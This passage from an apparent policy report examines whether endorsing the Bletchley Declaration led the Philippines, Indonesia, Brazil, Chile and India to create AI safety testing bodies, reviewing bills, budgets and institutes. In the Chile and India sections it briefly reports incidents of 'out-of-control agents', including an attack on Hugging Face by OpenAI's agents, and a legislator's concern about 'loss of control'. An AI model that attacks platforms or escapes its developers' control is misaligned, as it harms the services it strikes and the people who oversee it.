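By January 2026 a House working group was merging more than 20 AI bills into one act. Its head, Javier Miguel Benitez, wanted the House to pass the act by July 2026 and the president to sign it by January 2027. SunStar's *Benitez presents 24-month roadmap to unblock AI innovation* (2026) reports that he also planned a national computing centre, protection from unsafe systems and sandboxes for AI products. He said he wanted to stop AI projects from stalling at the pilot stage. The sandboxes and computing centre could help a testing team, but Benitez presented them as ways to get products into use.

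### A council by executive order

Marcos created the National Artificial Intelligence Council himself before that deadline, by signing Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026. The order also adopts an AI Governance Framework. The executive secretary, a senior member of the president's cabinet, chairs the council, and the head of the planning department is vice-chair. SunStar's *Marcos signs EO for AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists nine other member agencies, including the departments responsible for ICT, science, trade, finance and the budget.

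Under the framework's section on standards and assurance, the government will establish technical standards, "testing protocols, evaluation mechanisms, and conformity assessments", according to HeadTopics' *Marcos Jr Signs EO Establishing Philippine AI Governance Framework*, a news aggregator's summary. This is the closest either country has come to putting AI testing into an official instrument already in force. It goes further than Indonesia's questionnaire because it provides for tests as well as self-reported answers.

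Even so, it does not create the capacity to examine a model, because a testing protocol still needs people to carry it out. HeadTopics' *Philippines Creates National AI Council to Drive Investments and Governance* describes five working groups within the council, on institutions, data, capabilities, infrastructure and demand for AI. The group on institutions is supposed to plan how to strengthen the government's capacity for AI governance, which could include hiring evaluators. The tasks that SunStar lists do not include evaluating models, and regulators in each sector keep their existing powers. As with Nigeria's proposed audits, private firms might do the assessments.

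Neither SunStar nor HeadTopics gives a budget or staff numbers for the council. The council is well placed to obtain money, though, because the budget department is a member and one of the council's tasks is to bring AI investment into public budgeting. It must also report on progress within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so any decision on who will carry out tests should appear in a report fairly soon.

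The order also weakens the connection with the summits. DICT, which had represented the country at Bletchley and Seoul, was arguing in early 2025 that it should be responsible for AI governance, according to *SAMENA Trends* (2025), a telecoms industry publication. The planning department prepared the framework instead and now provides the council's secretariat, while DICT is only one of the members.

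### Deepfakes, jobs and investment

Philippine legislators have moved faster on harmful content than on AI governance in general. On 2 June 2026, the House approved a child online safety bill by 284 votes to none. The bill covers AI-generated abuse material and deepfakes, and would create a council for child online safety under the justice department (Quismorio, 2026, *House passes child online safety and right to information bills*).

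In the same month, the House passed a bill against false information by 286 votes to three. It covers undisclosed AI-generated images, video and audio, and sets prison terms of six to 12 years for knowingly spreading harmful falsehoods. The bill is now before the Senate, and journalists and researchers object that it would let the state decide what is false, according to The Straits Times' *Who decides what is fake news?*. Both bills regulate what people do with AI. Investigators might need forensic tools to recognise synthetic video, but doing so takes a much narrower skill than evaluating a model.

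Jobs and investment explain the new council better than the Bletchley Declaration does. In August 2026, three months before the order, a group of business advisers to the president used a meeting on education, workforce development and jobs to propose a national AI task force that would prepare the country for AI (Esguerra, 2026, *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*). The planning department expected its framework to close the gap in AI readiness between the Philippines and its neighbours, according to Inquirer's *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026). Jobs and investment are also prominent in the council's tasks, which include workforce training, data centres and private investment.

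Another bill, filed in October 2026, would create an Advanced Industries Development Authority to run an economic zone in New Clark City, north of Manila. The authority would not regulate AI. The House deputy speaker, Ronaldo Puno, told the Daily Tribune (*Puno*, 2026) that the authority would tie into Pax Silica, an initiative to build an AI industry based on free enterprise. He described Pax Silica as a non-binding agreement among 26 countries.

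A non-binding declaration can therefore help produce a proposal for a Philippine institution, and a politician can openly say that it did. Pax Silica offers the prospect of foreign investors and thousands of jobs, and a law for the zone would reassure those investors. The Bletchley Declaration offered nothing similar to a government that founded a testing body. The comparison is limited because Congress has not yet created the authority and the Philippines might have wanted the zone without Pax Silica.

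### How the two countries do on the four checks

The Philippines has a mandated AI council and Indonesia has only a draft task force, but both bodies are for coordinating policy, so neither country passes the check on a mandated body. Neither country has a known budget or team for evaluations, and neither took part in the International Network's joint exercises that produced Kenya's published tests. The ASEAN AI Safety Network might eventually let them share evaluators with their neighbours.

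The evidence of a link to the summits is stronger for Indonesia. Nezar, deputy minister of the ministry drafting the regulations, represented the country at Bletchley, promoted the circular, and has been the main spokesman for the draft. In May 2026 he cited the *International AI Safety Report*, noted that Indonesia supported it, and argued that safety must be part of the core design of AI, according to JawaPos' *Komdigi Tegaskan AI Tak Boleh Hanya Dikuasai Kepentingan Bisnis, Utamakan Kepentingan Masyarakat* (2026). The report was a product of Bletchley, but the ministry had already been working on the regulations for about ten months when he cited it.

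Indonesia also received British help. In July 2025 the two governments published a joint report on AI policy under a memorandum on digital transformation, according to Antara's *Indonesia, UK launch dialogue report guiding AI policy-making* (2025). VOI's *Komdigi Launches AI Policy Dialogue Country Report* describes it as a foundation for the national roadmap. Contacts made at Bletchley could have contributed, but the help came through a bilateral agreement. The only known result is a policy study, and there is no sign of a testing unit.

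Indonesia also had other international partners. According to Batam News Asia's *Indonesia Prepares AI Presidential Regulation to Balance Innovation and Accountability* (2026), a senior ministry official went to Tokyo in March 2026 for a forum of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, while the ministry was preparing the regulation. With UNESCO, Britain and the G7 all involved, the Bletchley signature can't be given much credit for the drafts.

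The best evidence that the summits influenced Philippine policy is that Batapa-Sigue wanted "standards and metrics" from Bletchley, and the 2026 framework includes standards and testing protocols. But these are common in AI policy, a different department wrote the framework, and the press accounts of the order do not mention the summits.

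## Brazil and Chile

Brazil and Chile each had an AI bill before Congress when their governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Chilean deputies had proposed theirs in April, and a Brazilian senator followed in May, so the summit can't have prompted either bill. It could still have led legislators to add safety testing or a public body to carry it out. Comparing the bills' texts from before and after the summit shows, at least partly, whether it did.

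### The Brazilian bill before Bletchley

Brazil's Congress had been considering AI bills since 2019. The oldest had seven articles and would have limited AI to assisting human decisions. A commission of jurists later reviewed several proposals along with foreign laws, and its work led to Bill 2338/2023. A July 2023 memo from the law firm Campos Thomaz, *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, describes the bill as largely inspired by European legislation.

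The bill sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), as Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it, would ban three practices as excessively risky: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, the exploitation of weaknesses such as age or disability, and unfair social scoring by the state. The police could use live biometric identification in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's permission. The bill also lists 14 high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and border control.

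Before putting a system on the market, a supplier would have to make a preliminary assessment of the system's class and keep a record of it. A public authority would start from this assessment but could overrule it, move the system to a higher class and order an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the system affects people. A supplier that had submitted a false or incomplete assessment could be penalised.

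The July 2023 memo is the most useful evidence on timing because it shows that safety testing was in the Brazilian bill more than three months before the summit. The memo's list of requirements for high-risk systems includes robustness tests, which check whether a system still works when conditions change or something goes wrong. The bill also included a principle of preventing "systemic risks" from unintended uses and unforeseen effects, which would fit in the Bletchley Declaration. Both provisions can be explained without the summit.

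The chapter on risk had only one sentence on general-purpose models. Suppliers would have to include the models' intended purposes in the preliminary assessment, so the risk class would depend on the use. A chatbot offered for medical diagnosis would be high-risk, but a model would not be high-risk merely because it could help someone plan a cyberattack. The authority could add systems to the high-risk list if they could cause irreversible harm, affected large numbers of people or were too opaque to supervise. It would first have to consult the public, hold a hearing and analyse the effects of the change, so it could not respond quickly to a dangerous new model.

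### What the Senate changed

Brazil's Senate approved a rewritten version of the AI bill on 10 December 2024, thirteen months after the Bletchley summit. According to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato (2024), the bill sorts systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights and sets up a national AI governance system under ANPD, the country's data protection authority. The 2023 text had mentioned only a "competent authority" in the federal administration, so the bill named a specific regulator only after the summit.

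ANPD was a natural choice for domestic reasons, though. In a preliminary analysis of the bill, it called itself a key authority for AI regulation because it guards privacy and data protection. It noted that the bill overlaps in many places with the data protection law it already enforces, and it supported regulatory sandboxes if they were designed for responsible innovation. These arguments are about the rights of people whose data a system uses. An authority set up to protect those rights could learn to evaluate models, but it would need engineers as well as lawyers.

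The Bletchley summit was mainly about general-purpose models, so any new duties on them would be a more promising place to look for its influence. But the EU adopted its AI Act, which has rules for such models, between the summit and the Senate vote, and the Brazilian bill had followed European law from the beginning. Unless the senators said otherwise, a similar duty in the Senate text would more likely have come from the AI Act than from the summit.

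The Senate's record of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, is mostly a list of amendments, numbered up to 244. It also describes a public hearing in September 2024 on self-regulation and good practice. The five speakers were a lawyer and guest professor, the director of a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, a lawyer for the national industry confederation, and representatives of a technology industry council and an information policy centre in Washington. None came from an AI safety institute. A hearing on self-regulation would naturally attract industry, but it was also a good opportunity to ask what the state should test itself.

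The bill's copyright rules would affect AI developers first. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), developers would have to publish a summary of the protected content they had used and, in many cases, pay rights holders. The summary requirement would apply as soon as the law was published, and the other copyright rules after 180 days. Most of the law would take effect only after 730 days.

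### The wait in the Chamber of Deputies

The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. The Senate had kept the basic procedure of the 2023 bill, a preliminary self-assessment, but moved it from Article 13 to Article 12. A special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Direitos na Rede (2025), a civil society coalition, meanwhile explained to the public why the self-assessment mattered.

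In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the text was still being drafted and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would not take place until after the elections. Companies still had to meet strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign. The court already existed and had an election to run, so it evidently had a stronger reason to act on AI than Congress did.

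On 5 November, the Chamber's record showed that the committee was still waiting for the opinion of Aguinaldo Ribeiro, its rapporteur since May 2025. No vote was scheduled, and no later vote has been found. The Rio Times counted about 40 related bills attached to this one. If the deputies change anything, the bill goes back to the Senate. Even if they had passed it unchanged in December 2026, most of it would not apply until the end of 2028, five years after the Bletchley summit.

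The institutions may also depend on a second bill, Bill 6.237/2025, which deals with AI governance. CGI.br, the committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, wrote a note on it before publishing separate recommendations on Bill 2338 in March 2026. Deputies could in principle pass the rules on risk in Bill 2338 and leave the organisation of the supervisors to the second bill.

Ribeiro did talk about frontier risk at a conference on 11 November, where he said that AI companies sometimes had trouble controlling their own systems and that leaders of big AI companies were worried about a "loss of control". Loss of control was also a central concern at Bletchley, but Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) reports no mention of the summit. Ribeiro also said that legislators still had no established references to guide them in writing rules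 for AI.

That last remark is fairly strong evidence against a link. The man drafting the Chamber's opinion had a declaration signed by his own government and three follow-up summits to refer to, and apparently did not regard them as guidance. (He could have said much the same of the EU's AI Act, which plainly did influence the bill, so the remark may have been partly an argument for flexible rules. He wanted a form of governance that allowed frequent updates.)

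### Brazil's AI plan and the missing Seoul endorsement

A testing team could also get funding from outside the bill. In her dissertation at the University of Brasília, Hungria treats the national AI plan, known as PBIA, as one of three main documents in Brazil's AI governance, alongside the older national strategy and Bill 2338. The plan's share for safety, auditing or evaluation has not yet been established, so the funding check remains open for Brazil. Even if the law gave ANPD the task of supervising AI, the agency could lack the staff to do it unless the plan or the ordinary budget paid for them.

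Brazil's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement is unexplained, but Brazil endorsed the Paris statement nine months later, so it probably had no lasting objection to the summits.

Unlike Brazil, Chile endorsed the Seoul ministerial text as well as the other two, but this made no visible difference. By late 2026, each country had an AI bill that had passed one house of Congress and was waiting in a committee of the other, and neither had a public body testing models. Two countries are a very small sample, and a change of government set Chile back, but if the Seoul text had been an important cause, there should be some sign of it in Chile.

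### Chile's two bills

The first Chilean bill, from April 2023, would have created a National AI Commission and procedures for authorising AI systems. According to the OECD summary, it would also have sorted systems by risk and imposed requirements on transparency, safety and accountability. Its sponsors modelled it on the EU's proposed AI Act. As in Brazil, the basic elements of an AI law had been drafted before the Bletchley summit.

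President Gabriel Boric's government then sent Congress its own bill, dated 7 May 2024, fifteen days before the ministers met in Seoul. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), which introduced the bill, defines AI in terms very close to the OECD's. The bill also drew on European rules and UNESCO principles. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) describes four risk levels based on how people use a system, which a technical advisory council would define. A future data protection agency would impose penalties. Companies could test products in controlled environments, and smaller firms would get special treatment.

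The government bill came six months after Bletchley, but most of the preparation can be traced to Congress. Slides by the science minister, Etcheverry (2024), show that deputies heard about 100 experts over eight months on the first bill, while the Senate organised five working groups with more than 100 specialists. Both efforts fed into the government bill and the national AI policy. Her list of foreign experience with regulation includes the EU's AI Act, the American executive order on AI, China's rules on recommendation algorithms, two UN agencies and the OECD, but not the summits. The list ends with "among others", so the omission isn't conclusive, but she would probably have included Bletchley if she had seen the bill as a response to it.

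The updated policy covers the conditions AI needs, such as infrastructure and skills, as well as its development and adoption, and its governance and ethics. Its action plan has 177 initiatives and involves 14 ministries. One of the initiatives may well touch on evaluation, but none to set up a public testing team was found.

The Chamber of Deputies approved a merged version of the two bills and sent it to the Senate (CADE Project, *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*). The bill's design was still controversial in December 2025, when two law professors and a mathematician at the Catholic University of Chile published a critique of its "tensions and limitations" (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025, in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*).

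### A new president and a lighter approach

José Antonio Kast's government, which replaced Boric's, wants a different law. In September, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) reported that the science ministry was preparing to replace the preventive European model with a more flexible one. The new version would drop the four risk classes, make certification and audits voluntary, and contain no fines specific to AI. Experts warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

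For safety testing, whether audits are voluntary or compulsory matters more than the number of risk classes. A company confident in its product may volunteer for an audit because a certificate helps with sales, but one that suspects a problem has good reason not to. Voluntary audits could still give Chilean evaluators work and practice, which is more than Chile has now, but they would not give a public body the right to examine a system against the supplier's wishes.

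The ministry had promised its text by the end of September 2026 but did not deliver it. On 26 October the Senate's committee on future challenges instead approved the existing bill in general. *Ley de IA en Chile* (Gandolfi, 2026) points out that such a vote supports only the idea of legislating and settles none of the articles. The committee proposed a 4 December deadline for amendments, subject to approval by the full Senate. No later vote has been found.

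The version the committee approved still has four risk levels and a body that would supervise and audit high-risk systems and impose fines, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). This is the closest Chile has come to letting a public body test AI. The power would cover deployment risk, such as a recruitment tool that discriminates, and an auditor might read documents rather than run the system. The government's amendments could remove the power before it takes effect.

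Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, would be an obvious source of technical help. So far it appears in the debate over the bill as an outside expert. Corvalán includes its manager's views on the government's change of direction. No law or decree was found that tasks CENIA with testing models for the state.

As in Brazil, warnings about advanced AI have recently reached Chile's Congress. La Tercera's *Entre Thiel y el Papa* quotes a left-wing deputy who says AI was little more than corridor talk until recently. Another deputy, Diego Schalper, says things changed in 2026. The article links the new interest to warnings about systems that can improve themselves, and to OpenAI's disclosure of further incidents involving out-of-control agents after the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Specialists in both houses had been working on AI since 2023, so the first deputy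 must have meant Congress as a whole. If he is right, Chile's signature at Bletchley did little to interest its legislators in frontier risk, and the events of 2026 did much more.

### What changed between the drafts

| Text | Date | How it sorts AI systems | Public supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Pacheco's bill | May 2023 | Banned and high-risk uses, with a first assessment by the supplier | An unnamed federal authority |
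| Brazil, Senate version | December 2024 | Risk levels based on effects on life and rights | A governance system under ANPD |
| Chile, deputies' bill | April 2023 | Risk classes | A National AI Commission and authorisation procedures |
| Chile, Boric government's bill | May 2024 | Four levels based on use | Penalties from a future data protection agency |
| Chile, Kast government's plan | September 2026 | No four-class system | Voluntary certification and audits |

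Supervisory arrangements changed in both countries after Bletchley, but neither moved towards a British-style institute. Brazil assigned supervision to its data protection authority, and Chile's government planned something similar. Chile's pre-summit bill arguably gave the state the most direct role, because it provided for authorisation.

Brazil's requirement for robustness tests also came before the summit, and its source was probably European. Chile's first bill had safety requirements too. The Bletchley declaration might have encouraged legislators to keep such provisions during two years of lobbying and amendments, and that effect would be harder to detect than a new clause. But neither Brazil's rapporteur nor Chile's minister is known to have used the declaration to defend the provisions.

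### The four checks in Brazil and Chile

Neither country meets the criterion of having a mandated body. Brazil is closer, because ANPD already exists and one house of Congress has voted to put it in charge of AI governance. However, ANPD is currently responsible for data protection, which does not automatically include studying AI's risks or testing models. Chile's position depends on whether the auditing power in its bill survives the government's amendments.

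We found no budget or staff for model testing in Chile. Whether Brazil has either depends on what its AI plan funds. Neither country took part in the International Network's joint exercises, and we found no safety tests published by a public body in either country.

The evidence linking either bill to the summits is weak, and some of the evidence for Brazil points against a link. Both bills predate the summits and have clear European origins, and the officials who shaped them cited other sources or none. Each government nominated a university academic to the *International AI Safety Report* panel, but neither nominee is known to have helped write the bill at home. Kenya's strategy associates its planned safety institute with Bletchley. No comparable passage has been found in the Brazilian or Chilean texts, although both countries have taken their legislation further than Kenya.

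## India's AI Safety Institute

On 30 January 2025, almost 15 months after India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute. India has since funded safety projects, invited partners to join the institute and advertised for a director, going further than Kenya, which has promised an institute in a strategy. India is therefore the strongest candidate for a country where a signature led to an institution. In October 2026, however, a senior official responsible for the institute still described its formal constitution as yet to happen.

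### The hub and the spokes

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore (a little over $1 billion) over five years. The mission focuses mostly on computing power, Indian-made models and start-ups, but its plan included tools for "safe, trusted and ethical" AI from the start, according to *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*, a notice on the prime minister's website, narendramodi.in. The tools fall under Safe and Trusted AI, one of the mission's seven pillars, and Vaishnaw placed the institute under the same pillar.

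The Press Information Bureau's official release, *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), describes a "hub and spoke" design. The institute is the hub and coordinates the spokes, which are universities, research bodies and companies. They carry out projects that use Indian data and take account of India's many languages and cultures.

In 2025, the government invited partners to apply by 9 June, according to the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs (2025). Universities, start-ups, established companies and government agencies could apply. According to IndiaAI's call, each chosen partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would allocate work to the cells and change it as needs changed. No list of chosen partners has turned up.

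This design has an advantage for a country with good engineering schools because researchers can stay in their own laboratories and the state doesn't have to attract them into government jobs. But the hub still needs people who know which tests to commission and can tell whether a cell has done them properly.

IndiaAI, which runs the mission, is one of several divisions of Digital India Corporation, a company that promotes digital government, according to the job notice *General Manager* (Digital India Corporation, 2025). An earlier recruitment notice describes the company as a not-for-profit under the Companies Act (Digital India Corporation, 2024). The institute would therefore have a modest legal status, as a unit within a division of a company. That probably makes it easy to hire people on contract, and also easy for a later minister to close the institute or give it other work.

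### Has it opened?

Official accounts differ. In March 2026, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described the institute as already working to build AI safety and trust. According to a summary on the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep, a government release in July stated that the institute "has been set up".

Yet IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), a job advertisement with a closing date of 2 June, made the future director responsible for finalising the institute's scope of work. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reported that the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said in October that the mission would add safety projects once the institute was formally constituted. The most likely explanation is that "AI Safety Institute" is already the name for a group of funded projects, while the hub that should direct them has no staff or settled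 remit.

The advertisement is also the clearest official statement that the institute should test models. The director would oversee evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), manage the partners, and develop standards that also suit other developing countries. The advertisement was for one contract post in New Delhi. No appointment or staff figure for the institute has come to light.

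The mission's chief executive and chief operating officer who attended the January 2025 announcement have also both been replaced. Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO* reported that, after a vacancy, the government gave the chief executive's job to Saurabh Vijay in addition to his existing duties. He also runs the authority responsible for India's national identity numbers, so he is unlikely to have much time for a new testing body.

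### A very small share of a large budget

Only a small share of the mission's budget is for safety. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) lists ₹4,563.36 crore for computing and ₹20.46 crore for Safe and Trusted AI. The safety pillar gets about 0.2% of the total, or a little over $2 million for five years. The mission's allowance for overheads and contingencies is five times as large.

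The pillar also has to pay for what are now 13 research projects. Dividing all the money equally among them would give each about ₹1.6 crore and leave nothing for the hub. No separate budget for the institute has turned up. Even the whole pillar's five-year allocation is about a fifth of the American institute's early budget, and higher American salaries alone can't explain so large a difference.

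The mission has also spent much less than planned. It spent ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a note from an Indian think tank. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26 but cut the estimate to ₹800 crore, and allocated ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its outlay in three years.

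These figures don't show how much the safety pillar spent, but the institute's slow start is hard to blame on a shortage of money, because the cut in 2025–26 alone was nearly 60 times the pillar's five-year allocation. Computing is not an obvious obstacle either. The mission had secured more than 45,000 graphics processors by June 2026, and Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80% of them were idle. India has the computing that Kenya lacked, but there is no known team to use it for tests.

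### What the projects do

The mission had chosen its first eight safety projects by the time Vaishnaw announced the institute:

| Project | Who is doing it |
|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee |
| Reducing bias | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| Explaining AI decisions | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology and a company |
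| Protecting privacy | IIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, IIIT Delhi and the Telecom Engineering Centre |
| Ethical certification, with a tool called Nishpaksh | IIIT Delhi and the Telecom Engineering Centre |
| Auditing algorithms, with a tool called Parakh | Civic Data Labs |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vidyapeetham and the Telecom Engineering Centre |

Only the last three are mainly about examining AI systems. The other five are research into making systems fairer, more private or easier to understand. Almost all of this work concerns deployment risk, which is a reasonable priority for a country with hundreds of millions of potential users. None of the eight is about whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

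A project on machine unlearning, for example, can be very different from a model test. Suppose a company trains a model on hospital records and a patient then withdraws consent. Deleting the patient's record does not remove what the model learned from it, and retraining the model without the record may be very expensive. An unlearning method instead adjusts the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. To check the result, researchers can compare the adjusted model with one trained without the record, and try to extract the patient's details from both. They also have to check that the adjusted model still works well on everything else. If the IIT Jodhpur team succeeds, developers will have a useful tool, but nobody will know more about the safety of any particular product. No results from the project with figures or a named model have turned up.

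The mission's second round of projects, which opened in December 2024 before the institute was announced, was closer to safety testing. It sought proposals on risk assessment, deepfake detection, watermarking, ethical frameworks and stress testing. IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* asked for tools suited to India's social and linguistic conditions. Press Information Bureau (2025) reported in October 2025 that the mission had received more than 400 proposals and chosen five, with help from a committee whose members came from several sectors. One known result is Saakshya, a deepfake detection framework from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras.

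In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the 13 projects covered areas including algorithm auditing, AI forensics and the security of generative AI, according to Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission*. There is no known published test of a named model by the institute, and no known agreement to give the institute a model before its release.

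The institute could start by testing Indian models, which would not require persuading a foreign company. The mission is supporting 20 of them, and in November 2026 the government presented three, including EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model that can run offline. The ministry could make a safety test a condition of support. This would be a little awkward, because the mission would be paying for both the models and the people testing them, but publishing every result would help.

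### The governance guidelines and other bodies

India's AI Governance Guidelines, released on 5 November 2025, recommended several new national institutions, including an AI safety institute, a governance group, and a technology and policy expert committee. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) describes the guidelines as putting innovation ahead of restraint. The safety institute had by then existed on paper for nine months, so the recommendation is another sign that it had yet to take shape.

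Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reported that the IT ministry has since formed the other two bodies, the expert committee and the governance group, which it set up in April 2026 to coordinate ministries. Both can advise on policy without engineers to run tests, which may be why they came first. The Philippines has also moved faster on coordination than on testing.

In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He said AI needed a "techno-legal approach" combining law and technical solutions, and that industry would have to do most of the regulating, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. If companies mostly regulate themselves, the state has more reason to have people who can check their claims.

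Meanwhile, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, taking steps* (2026), India's existing computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ran ten exercises in June and July 2026 on resilience to cyber threats from frontier AI, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. The exercises prepare banks and power companies for attacks that use AI, but do not measure what any model can do. They still show that the Indian state can act quickly on frontier risks when an agency already has staff and a clear job.

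India was not a founding member of the International Network, and no evidence has turned up that it has joined since. The network's exercise to test AI agents included Hindi and Telugu, so other governments' testers have published more about how agents behave in these two Indian languages than India's institute has.

### Why India announced an institute

The institute's name and general idea almost certainly owe something to Bletchley, where Britain launched its own institute. The effect of India's signature is harder to identify. The official release of January 2025 highlights recognition at Davos but does not mention any AI summit. A month earlier, in an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, the government said the planned institute was justified by the need for "guardrails". It said it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies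 on the institute's scope and operation. Kenya's strategy contains better documentary evidence of a link.

The Paris summit, which India helped organise, may have influenced the timing. Vaishnaw made his announcement less than two weeks before it opened, and a new institute would have given India something to present there. But the government had held its consultation by December, so the summit could at most have sped up a plan already under way.

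Vaishnaw's other announcements that day suggest a more domestic motive. He presented a pool of 18,693 processors, invited proposals for Indian foundation models, and said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, could run on Indian servers after security checks. The release does not assign those checks to the institute. The institute was a small part of a package for building an Indian AI industry less dependent on foreign models. This also explains why it sits inside an industrial programme and why its projects are mostly about building tools.

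India's wish to host a summit may have been another reason to announce an institute, but it does not seem to have been a strong reason to have it running in time for the event. The India AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, more than three months before the deadline for applications to be the institute's director.

The summit's own texts came too late to have prompted the announcement. They include the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and a Guidance Note on AI Governance, according to SuperKalam (2026), another exam-preparation site. The summit's name used "impact" where Britain had used "safety", which fits the mission's emphasis on putting AI to use. The texts could have encouraged the ministry to look for a director that spring, but the guidelines had already given it a domestic reason to do so three months before the summit.

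By late 2026 officials and commentators were citing more recent events. Shrivastava pointed to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reasons for "proper regulation and guardrails". If the institute opens soon, these events will probably have contributed more than a declaration from 2023.

### The critics and the government's case

The fullest criticism comes from Rudra Chaudhuri, who works for an initiative of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. In *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, published in Hindustan Times in October 2026, he argued that India could not test frontier models, or the standards that companies and foreign institutes were developing for them. No Indian body, public or private, works solely on testing the models that reach Indian users. He also wants the armed forces to have tests they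 can trust, so that the company selling a military system is not the only one to vet it.

His diplomatic argument is that India has a voice in many of the forums writing AI rules, but that "a voice without evidence carries little weight". Shrivastava illustrated the problem a few days later when he said that China and the United States should not make safety rules without India, but had to describe India's institute as unfinished at the same event.

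Chaudhuri thinks the institute matters as much as India's Atomic Energy Commission or its space agency, and should not be "one more administrative unit tucked inside a ministry". The comparison is probably too grand, because those bodies built reactors and rockets, whereas a useful testing team can be quite small. The first safety institutes were also all part of government, and a director, a budget and permission to publish would matter more than independence from the ministry.

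Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, made a more specific complaint at the same event as Shrivastava, saying that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". His institute works on two of the mission's projects, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as an outsider's. Chaudhuri is slightly more positive. He says that work on Indian benchmarks is under way, but that a benchmark is only useful if some institution can test models against it.

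The government bases its case on the 13 projects and the plan for more. It can fairly say that these build skills and tools a future institute will need, and that a country with India's universities has little reason to copy Britain's centralised model. The hub-and-spoke design would answer the critics well if the hub were working. For now, the projects can produce an auditing tool, but no one is responsible for using it on a popular chatbot and publishing the result.

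### India and the four checks

India partly meets the criterion of having a mandated body. The cabinet approved a mission that includes safety tools, and IndiaAI is responsible for carrying it out, so a public institution is tasked with supporting research on AI's risks. But the institute itself has not been formally constituted, according to Shrivastava, and no order assigning it to test models has been found.

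India also partly passes the check on funding. The safety pillar has a budget line, which Kenya's planned institute lacks, but none of the money is known to be for the hub, and the institute has no known director or evaluators. India fails the check on published tests, which Kenya passes with far less money and computing power.

The summits plausibly influenced the idea of an institute and perhaps the date of its announcement. Their link to the projects is weak, because the mission had begun selecting them before the announcement and they follow from its industrial aims. An order establishing the institute would be the best place to look for stronger evidence, especially if it cited membership of the International Network or a summit promise as a reason for the expense.

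## Countries that did not sign at Bletchley: South Africa, Malaysia and Eswatini

Malaysia, South Africa and Eswatini are not on the list of governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Malaysia's government announced an AI safety institute on 28 July 2026, about eighteen months after India did. South Africa had proposed a safety institute in April. The standards authority of Eswatini, a southern African kingdom of just over a million people, launched an AI safety centre in October.

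Nobody knows what the eight signatories would have done without signing, so their records alone can't show what effect signing had. Countries that did not sign at Bletchley offer a partial comparison. If they planned similar bodies at a similar pace, signing explains little about why the signatories planned theirs. South Africa, Malaysia and Eswatini are not known to have refused to sign. Britain chose the guests, so their absence probably reflects Britain's choices more than their own views on AI safety. They are therefore a fairer comparison than governments that read the declaration and rejected it.

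### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, after the cabinet approved it. According to the law firm Bowmans, the policy would create a National AI Safety Institute, along with an AI commission or office, a regulator, an ethics board, an ombudsperson and an insurance "superfund".

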